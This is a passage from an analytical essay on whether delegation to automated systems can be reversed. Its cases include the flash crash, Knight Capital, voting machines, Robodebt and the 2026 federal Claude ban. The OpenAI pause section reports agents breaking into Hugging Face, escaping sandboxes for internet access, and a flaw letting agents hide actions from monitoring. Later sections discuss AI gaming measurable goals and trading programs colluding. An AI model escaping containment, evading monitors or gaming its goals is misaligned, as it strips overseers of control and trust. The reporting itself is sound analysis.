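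The program sold more when trading was heavier, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had appeared. Something like this happened in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while increasing their holdings by only about 200. The price fell by 1.7% in about the same time.

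At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed and soon began to rise.

By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some suspected false data, others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, and many withdrew. With few real offers left, some shares traded at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, such as a penny or $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

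Some firms went back to trading by hand during the crisis, but their traders could follow only some of the shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. This is a small but direct observation of people taking the task back at short notice. A planned return would be easier, since much of the volume came from programs trading with one another and would disappear along with them.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. It classes only 16 of more than 15,000 trading accounts as high-frequency traders, and these accounted for about 34% of trading volume before the crash. The 16 did not significantly change their behaviour while prices fell. Their combined holdings stayed within about 4,000 contracts on all four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts. The market could fail without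 any program malfunctioning, and inspecting each program on its own might have found nothing wrong.

Researchers and regulators have not fully agreed on the cause. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty the next year to spoofing and fraud. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. Investigators needed five years to identify one of the people involved, even though they had a timed record of every trade, which is far better evidence than anyone has about most harms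 from automation.

Regulators acted quickly. Staff released preliminary findings on 18 May, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. They could move this fast because existing law already gave them the power they needed over the exchanges.

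### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The 2012 update reused the switch that turned the old function on.

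When the market opened, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and didn't stop, turning 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in an account with a $2 million limit, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

People were supposed to catch such errors. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but they did not act on them. Knight's main risk screen depended entirely on someone watching it, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the system from the market.

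The SEC fined Knight $12 million, the agency's first penalty under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. Knight also had to hire a consultant to review its controls, including whether its limits would stop orders automatically.

The SEC criticized Knight largely for relying on people where it needed software. This makes sense, since nobody can review 1,500 trades a second. But correcting the fault meant delegating more than before, because programs now had to supervise trading as well as carry it out.

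Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders, so it remained unprepared for a different fault.

### What the safeguards achieved

Regulators and exchanges now rely mainly on trading halts, price bands and checks on orders before they reach the market. Each seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than their wide use suggests.

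The five-second halt in 2010 came just before prices recovered, which is encouraging, but halts always come after unusually large price moves, and some prices would have recovered anyway. American market-wide halts now start when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. They stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and an industry working group that included the exchanges that run them concluded that they had worked as intended.

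In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits were triggered on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Investors probably rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. The authorities suspended the rule the next day. A trading rule is easy to reverse when one regulator controls it and nobody has built a business on it.

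Since 2013, American exchanges have also used price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands should prevent most trades at a penny or $100,000. But on 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in about 470 shares and funds, and some funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held. Traders would normally buy such a fund and sell the shares it holds until the prices matched, but this is hard when trading in those shares has stopped.

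Software also sets the price bands, and it can fail. On 3 June 2024, faulty bands triggered trading halts in dozens of stocks, and the NYSE displayed Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth over $600,000 each, at about $185. The exchange cancelled the resulting trades.

Checks on orders may have prevented many errors that nobody has counted. Knight's case shows only that a rule requiring checks does not ensure that they work. An error in May 2022 gives a better idea of their effect. A Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this and let $189 billion through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices still fell sharply for a few minutes.

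### Nine weeks without a trading floor

The NYSE still has a trading floor, though a much smaller one than before. The exchange closed the floor on 23 March 2020 because of the coronavirus and traded only electronically until 26 May. The closure affected shares listed on the NYSE but not those on Nasdaq, an electronic exchange, so researchers could compare the two to estimate what people on the floor had contributed.

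*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for NYSE shares relative to similar Nasdaq shares, and that prices became less accurate. Pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Roesch said there that the floor helps people pass on information in a way electronic trading cannot, and that clients can give a broker some discretion over how to trade. A 2020 draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, reported the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine.

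Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, looked only at the closing auction and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Most investors had to commit their closing orders by 3:50 p.m., while floor brokers could enter and cancel some orders until ten seconds before the close. Before the floor shut, the matched volume that the exchange reported at 3:55 averaged 56% of the final total. During the closure it averaged 84%, so investors had a much better idea of where the price was heading. The improvement disappeared when the floor reopened.

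Both results could be right. The floor may help with difficult trades during the day, while the brokers' privileges make the closing auction less transparent for everyone else. Hu and Murphy suggest that these privileges may partly subsidise firms that have other duties on the floor. They also estimate that fees on such orders brought the NYSE an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018, which gives the exchange a financial reason to keep the floor. It published a study defending floor trading shortly before reopening, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020).

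Reopening the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor returned work from automated systems to people, but on a small scale. The floor had been closed for nine weeks, and the traders still had their skills, their employers and rules that reserved some tasks for them. Even so, the exchange limited how many could return at first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). The other 12 American exchanges had no floor traders to bring back.

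These few traders resemble the bank's small reserve of loan officers, but nobody has shown that they could take over if the computers failed. The backup for an automated exchange is now another automated exchange. When a technical fault stopped trading on the NYSE for several hours on 8 July 2015, investors used other electronic exchanges instead. The SEC (2016) found that $87.3 billion of NYSE-listed shares changed hands that day, well within the usual range, though the prices on offer for small companies' shares worsened.

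### The race for speed

The reforms after 2010 dealt with sudden failures, but automated trading also has a steady cost, which economists have measured and regulators have mostly not addressed. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of this cost on ordinary days. High-frequency traders usually accounted for 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's posted price, but for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose. They were very often the first to buy at a price that was about to become outdated.

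Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained in a 2015 article why this raises costs for everyone else. In an invented example, a share is worth 10.00 and a trading firm offers to sell it at 10.01 and buy it at 9.99. Ninety times an hour, an ordinary investor trades one share with the firm and pays it 0.01. Ten times an hour, public news moves the share's value by 0.10. The firm tries to change its prices, but its rivals see the same news and try to trade at the old ones first. A rival that succeeds gains 0.09 from the firm.

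Exchanges process messages one at a time, so even if all the firms are equally fast, the firm with the old prices will usually lose a race against many others. By posting prices it also gives up its own chance to be one of the winners. It will therefore post them only if investors pay it as much as the whole prize, and here they do:

- Investors pay 90 × 0.01 = 0.90 an hour.
- The races are worth 10 × 0.09 = 0.90 an hour.

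A firm that buys faster computers wins more races, so its rivals buy them too, but the prize stays at 0.90 and investors still pay for it. Budish, Cramton and Shim found this pattern in the prices of the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of an opportunity to profit from a price difference between the two fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. They estimated that the opportunities in this one pair were worth about $75 million a year.

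Under a proposed system called frequent batch auctions, exchanges would collect orders and match them all at a single price at short, regular intervals. With an auction every tenth of a second, a firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would gain from its speed only if news arrived in the last thousandth of the interval. Even then, several firms would usually see the news in time and bid against each other, so most of the 0.09 gain would go to the seller.

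Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the races directly in a 2022 article. They used messages firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over about two months in 2015, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data omit. There was about one race a minute in each large company's shares. Races usually lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that races cost investors about 0.005% of what they trade and that the prize is worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide total is rough because it is extrapolated from one exchange.

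For someone buying $10,000 of shares, the cost is about 50 cents. Hardly any investor would campaign over that, as Olson's theory predicts, while each of the six firms has a great deal to lose. The exchanges also benefit, because they sell fast connections, data and space for computers close to their own. Budish and Shim, with Robin Lee, later argued that if one exchange adopted batch auctions, others would soon copy it, which would wipe out both its gains and the income exchanges earn from selling speed. Existing exchanges therefore have little reason to adopt them first.

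A regulator could get around this by ordering all exchanges to change on one date, as Britain's regulator in effect did when it ended LIBOR. None has done so for share trading. Some exchanges in Europe and the United States run batch auctions alongside continuous trading, and the American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches for many years, switched in March 2020 to continuous trading, which investors elsewhere were used to.

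Even a full switch to batch auctions would have corrected a fault without reversing the delegation, since computers would still do the trading. Batch auctions failed to spread although their supporters had a clear diagnosis and a workable design. The faults that regulators fixed had caused visible chaos on a particular day, whereas the race for speed costs investors a few cents at a time and rarely makes the news.

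### Newer AI in the market

Most of the programs in these episodes followed rules that a person had written. Firms are now adding systems that learn from data, whose behaviour their own staff may find harder to predict. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It added that a trading system might learn that turmoil is profitable and try to cause it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, reported that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data, but like the Committee it did not propose giving trading back to people.

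Some experimental evidence suggests that trading programs can learn to collude. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) let programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs came to trade less aggressively against one another, which kept their profits high at other traders' expense, although nobody had instructed them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Nobody has shown that this happens in real markets. If it did, no crash would alert anyone, and investigators would have to prove collusion among programs that had never made an agreement.

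### Would anyone want human traders back?

Ordinary investors have good reason to prefer the present system, because trading has become much cheaper. Until 1997 the smallest step between American share prices was usually an eighth of a dollar, so buying and selling 100 shares at the posted prices cost at least $12.50. Since 2001 the smallest step for most shares has been one cent, and the same trades in a heavily traded share can cost $1. Automation explains only part of this saving, and the smaller price step explains another part. Trading costs fell for large companies when the NYSE automated its published prices, share by share, in 2003, but costs rose somewhat, at least at first, when it automated the matching of buy and sell orders in 2006 and 2007.

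Human traders also had faults. In the 1990s Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. They later paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits. In 2004 five firms of NYSE specialists paid more than $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of their customers' orders. Returning trading to people would bring back these problems along with any benefit from their judgement.

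Someone who thinks slow change can be corrected can therefore treat automated trading as a success. That view holds only if the remaining harm is small compared with the savings, which seems to be true for ordinary share trading. The flash crash was over within the hour, Knight's owners bore most of Knight's loss, and the race for speed costs investors much less than they have saved. These failures were also easier to correct because they were sudden, computers had recorded every trade, and regulators could change the rules without waiting for a legislature. A bank's unfair loan refusals lack the first two of these advantages and perhaps the third.

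Regulators have corrected trading programs for almost forty years, but over that time the means of trading without them disappeared. The number of people on the NYSE floor has fallen from several thousand to several hundred, every other American exchange relies on computers alone, and the firms that tried manual trading in 2010 could not keep up. For this to be a loss rather than a sensible choice, there would have to be a serious harm that only human trading could cure, and nobody has found one. Regulators could respond even to collusion among learning programs, which might seem the most likely candidate, by banning those programs and requiring simpler ones like those traders used in 2010. No government has tried to restore human trading, so the cost of doing so is unknown.

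## Delegations that were reversed

Outside share trading, governments and companies have taken some tasks back from machines, but usually only in part. Some well-known reversals were just a change of supplier or a short pause.

### Voting on paper again

Dutch towns adopted voting machines during the 1990s, and by 2006 about nine in ten voters used one. Nedap, a Dutch manufacturer, made most of them. Voters pressed a button, and the machine stored their choices and added them up when the polls closed. It kept no paper ballots, so poll workers had nothing to recount.

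In October 2006 a Dutch campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers showed on television that anyone who had a few minutes alone with a Nedap voting machine could swap its chips and make it miscount. The group could also sometimes tell how people voted by picking up the machine's radio signals. Nobody had evidence that anyone had rigged a Dutch election, but the government withdrew its approval of another manufacturer's machines weeks before that November's election, and of the rest in 2007. In May 2008 it decided that everyone would vote on paper with a red pencil. Poll workers have counted the ballots by hand ever since, which takes longer, and the towns could no longer use the machines they had bought.

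Far fewer Germans had switched to voting machines. About two million used Nedap machines in the 2005 parliamentary election, and two voters, a father and son, challenged the result. On 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the regulation allowing the machines was unconstitutional. The judges held that elections must be public, so citizens must be able to check the main steps of voting and counting without special technical knowledge. Better security alone would not have met this standard, because ordinary voters could not have checked that either. The judges did not ban all voting machines, and they let the 2005 result stand because they saw no sign of errors. Returning to paper was easy because some 46 million Germans had voted that way in the same election.

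Ireland spent more than €50 million on about 7,500 voting machines, tried some of them in 2002, and put them all in storage after experts questioned their reliability. The government abandoned them in 2009 and later sold them for scrap for about €70,000. As the running-cost rule predicts, the money already spent did not stop the government from giving them up. Storing them cost money every year, and voting had continued on paper throughout.

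The United States went back to paper ballots but kept machines to count them. After Florida's disputed presidential vote in 2000, Congress gave the states more than $3 billion to improve their elections, and many counties bought touchscreens that kept no paper record. In November 2006, the touchscreens in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice from about 18,000 voters in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Federal investigators later found no fault in the machines, and many researchers blamed a confusing screen layout, but there were no paper ballots to check. In 2007 Florida's legislature told the counties to switch to paper ballots read by scanners, at a cost of about $28 million.

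Other states took longer. Virginia banned its last paperless machines in September 2017, two months before an election for governor, and the counties and cities that used them found replacements in time. Georgia adopted paperless touchscreens in 2002 and kept them until a federal judge barred their use after 2019. The new system cost more than $100 million. The share of American votes with a paper record rose from about four in five in 2016 to well over nine in ten in 2020.

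Americans therefore took back the ability to check the count, but scanners still do the counting. Shasta County, California, tried to go further. Its supervisors cancelled the contract for their voting machines in 2023 and planned to count by hand, but the state passed a law that year that stopped them in almost all elections. Counting by hand is also more work in America, where a ballot may list dozens of contests, than in the Netherlands, where voters usually make one choice.

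### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency checks whether people on benefits reported their earnings correctly. Its officers used to compare the reports with tax records and, if they differed, look for evidence such as payslips before deciding that someone owed money. In 2015 the government began replacing most of this work with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software divided a person's annual income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. People whose average was higher than the earnings they had reported had to prove otherwise, and those who couldn't received a bill.

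Suppose someone earned nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reported this while claiming benefits. They then found a job and earned 2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The software averaged their annual income of 26,000 to 1,000 a fortnight, so it calculated that they had failed to report 13,000 of earnings while on benefits.

The agency had been checking about 20,000 cases a year, and with the software it started up to 20,000 a week. Complaints were in the news by early 2017, and members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government, which had already counted the expected savings in its budgets, did not appeal those rulings, so no court examined the method then. It relied on averages alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

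The refunds and compensation cost far more than the checks the software had replaced. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government refunded what they had paid, cancelled the remaining debts, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it had no legal basis, according to the July 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

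The agency still uses computers to find discrepancies, but officers must now have better evidence than an average before they claim a debt. Returning this decision to people was simple because the agency still had officers who knew how to make it. The government could have ended the scheme at any time, but it took almost three years to act after the harm became public.

### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

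The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had cared too much about cost and that quality had suffered. It began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

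Klarna kept the assistant and started with only a handful of new recruits, though many news reports treated the hiring as a U-turn. Later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the hiring. The company had added the option of a human agent for customers who wanted one, which is closer to correcting the delegation than to revoking it.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were actually increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the 45 roles and told the staff they could keep them, though it also kept the bot. The bank lost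 little by reversing the cuts beyond the workers' wages and some embarrassment, because the delegation had lasted only weeks and the workers were still available.

### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he allowed a six-month phase-out, Michigan Public reported in *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

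Agencies that used Claude lightly gave it up within days. About 100 engineers at the Treasury moved to other companies' coding tools, and a spokesman described the switch as easy, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The government's personnel office was still testing Claude, so it just stopped using it. NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot* (2026) reported that the State Department switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model. The department had designed the chatbot to work with several models.

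The Pentagon had much more to replace. Claude was the first AI model approved for its classified networks, and engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. In March, Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch because they thought Claude was better than its rivals. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. One official said staff were now doing some tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel. This returned work to people, but the official considered it wasteful.

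About 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, who is quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. That was a little over seven months after the order, which was past the six-month deadline but sooner than the contractor had expected.

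The accounts of Maven conflict. Michael said all work on the platform had moved "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, quotes people familiar with the department who said it was still using Claude a week before its announcement, including in operations against Iran. Several said Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael had an interest in reporting quick progress, and some of the BBC's sources work for contractors who may have preferred Claude, so it is hard to know how long the most difficult part took.

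Nearly all the work went to other AI suppliers. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake had been to depend on a single model, and it now uses several. Because it can switch between them, the department has less reason to keep people who can work without AI, as does a bank that can easily change suppliers. One official told Vincent that staff must now run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

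Meanwhile the courts undid part of the order. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended it but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). Staff at the health department and other agencies then got Claude back with their old conversations intact (TechRadar, *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*). In August Lin ruled that the government's actions were unlawful. However, a Washington appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September by two votes to one (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

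On 27 October the government's purchasing agency announced that federal agencies could buy Claude at a 40% discount with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The president had ordered every agency to stop using Claude eight months earlier.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI interrupted its use of AI in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some work with its frontier models on its research computers. OpenAI wrote that meeting higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause training, evaluation and inference (running a trained model) for its most capable models in any setting where they could use tools.

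OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company told teams of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. It fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

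METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

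This was a correction, because OpenAI stopped the models to repair the barriers around them and then resumed using them. As at Knight Capital, the repair also increased delegation, because agents searched for the flaws and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. The pause is good evidence that a company can stop its most advanced models quickly when it wants to. But 11 days is too short to show what OpenAI would lose by working without them, and the company could presumably keep using its less capable models.

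### Five conditions compared

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might make a return easier. In the last two rows, the organisation kept delegating to AI.

| Case | People still had the old method | Harm was visible | Blame was clear | One authority could decide | Rivals gained little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting | Yes | Only a risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German voting | Yes | Only a risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
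| American paper records | Yes | Partly | Disputed | No, mostly state by state | Yes |
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Only after years | Yes | Yes |
| Klarna | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a small return |
| Commonwealth Bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 45 jobs |
| Claude at the Pentagon | For some tasks | No, the dispute was about terms | Disputed | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's pause | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

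Two conditions held in all six cases where people took back some work or kept jobs that a company had planned to cut. People still had the old method, and rivals gained little from the return. Each of the other three conditions was missing or incomplete at least once. The Dutch and German authorities acted on a risk before anyone had shown that it had caused harm. The United States made the return without one authority in charge, but it took more than a decade.

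Elections and welfare offices have no competitors, so a town that counts votes by hand doesn't lose its voters to a faster town. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank do have competitors, but they gave so little work back to people that the extra cost hardly mattered. A bank that had dismissed all its loan officers would have to give much more work back to people while competing with rivals that approved loans in seconds.

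The Pentagon and OpenAI had strong rivals and kept delegating. This fits the pattern, but there are only two such cases, and neither organisation wanted to return the work to people in the first place. The table omits Britain's exit from coal and the Swedish and LIBOR switches because they replaced one system or rule with another and gave no task back to people.

The table includes only delegations that were reversed, so it cannot show how often people reverse a delegation, or that the two conditions shared by the six cases caused the reversals. Suppose 1,000 firms replace staff with software, 900 of them could still do the work by hand, and six of those 900 go back. Someone who studied only those six would find that all of them could still do the work by hand, yet more than 99% of the firms that could do so never went back.

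News coverage makes the sample even less representative. Journalists write about famous companies that reverse their decision, but rarely about the many firms that keep their chatbots. They also miss firms that quietly drop a chatbot after a failed trial, so the true rate of reversal could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

To measure how often delegations are reversed, researchers would have to list delegations when they begin and follow all of them for years. The inventories of AI uses that US agencies publish each year could be a starting point. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for 2025 and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. But the inventories leave out military and national security uses, and they vary in detail. The Treasury's did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products.

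## The argument that society-wide delegation cannot be undone

Dutch towns went back to counting ballots by hand, and Australian officials took back decisions about welfare debts, while people in both countries still did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when AI does most of the work everywhere. A government that wanted to return tasks to people would then need help from firms, officials and voters who had come to depend on AI.

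Applied to the question of return, their argument has four premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.
2. As AI takes over people's work, people lose the influence that this need gave them.
3. Firms and states that refuse to delegate lose out to rivals that don't.
4. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to repair the others.

If all four hold, people may one day want to take back the tasks they delegated and be unable to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this as losing the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates. People could lose this ability even if they remained numerous and rich.

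### Why institutions serve people

Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. Harmful ideas have also needed believers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them.

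People sometimes use this dependence deliberately, as when they strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies and governments respond to people's needs even when nobody is trying to make them. Both kinds of influence weaken if AI can replace people; a strike, for example, does little harm to a company that can run without its workers.

Suppose a government collects 60 in taxes on wages and 10 in taxes on AI companies (the figures are invented). A law that returns some jobs to people would add 6 to the wage taxes and halve the taxes on AI companies, so the government would gain 1. After decades of delegation, it collects 10 from wages and 60 from AI companies. Returning the same number of jobs would still add 6, but halving the taxes on AI companies would now cost 30, so the government would lose 24.

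The main historical evidence for this premise comes from states funded by oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can be less accountable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists still dispute how much oil weakens democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. Few of them work, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote. The researchers could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no state has ever had a population it could do without. They say the state's dependence on its people is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has observed the loss of influence that the second premise predicts.

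### How one loss leads to another

People might hope to use one system to repair another, for example by passing laws when companies harm them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between systems can also spread the damage. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes.

Fixing a problem in one part of society can also shift it to another. Suppose a government taxes the banks' software and uses the money to support the loan officers who lost their jobs. This protects their income, but it makes them depend on the government, which now depends on the software for revenue. The loan officers can no longer strike to get their jobs back, though they can still vote for it.

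Protest might also become less effective. Governments have had to be careful because a large enough revolt could overthrow them, particularly if soldiers refused to suppress it. The researchers expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early, using machines in place of soldiers who might refuse. They also expect AI to make laws so complex that people could not understand or challenge them without AI's help.

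Giving people a formal way to object may not solve this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an official register of complaints makes people trust a system and lets institutions delegate more. Something similar happened with Robodebt, when tribunal members rejected individual debts while the scheme continued. But a court case eventually forced the government to concede that the method was unlawful, so formal channels did work, though slowly.

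The fourth premise is also weaker than it first appears, because if the links between systems are neutral, as Kulveit and colleagues say, they can spread repairs as well as damage. For example, voters were able to restrict data centres in November 2026 because their political influence had not yet weakened along with their economic influence.

The researchers say that people could become unable to recover, but that they can still intervene now. They list the location of any tipping point as a question for research. Their argument therefore gives a reason to expect that reversing delegation will become harder, but no way to tell how much time is left.

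### Repairs that stop working

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) had already described how people could lose the ability to correct their course if researchers failed to build AI that tries to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if researchers succeeded, because each system could do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people need.

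Christiano expects AI to be best at goals that are easy to measure. If a police force used AI to reduce *reported* crime, for example, the AI could discourage victims from reporting. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, people would need AI to fix these problems too, and it would again pursue something easy to measure. Eventually millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own goal, would work against any large reform that interfered with those goals. Incomes might rise for a while, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

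Christiano also describes a sudden failure in which many automated systems break down together, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. A society that relied on them for everything might not recover. It could prepare by reducing its dependence on AI, but this might be very expensive, and governments may not pay for it without a serious warning. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them.

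Successful repairs to automated systems may weaken the incentive to keep people who could take over, which is a worry for anyone who relies on correction. Regulators and exchanges repaired automated trading well enough after each failure that nobody had much reason to pay for a large reserve of human traders. This has been a sensible saving so far, and would become a mistake only if a failure occurred that the repairs could not contain.

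Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller harms could accumulate until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She imagines a world in 2040 where AI has spread false information, made cyberattacks and surveillance easier, and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each harm makes the others worse. For instance, people who no longer trust official information are harder to organise during a cyberattack.

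Her argument allows for partial recoveries, and an example with invented figures shows why they may not be enough. Suppose a society's ability to cope starts at 100, and the society collapses if this falls below 50. Each crisis takes away 10, and people restore 8 before the next one, so the level is 98 after the first recovery. People would see 21 successful recoveries before the 22nd crisis, which is no larger than the first, lowers the level from 58 to 48 and causes the collapse.

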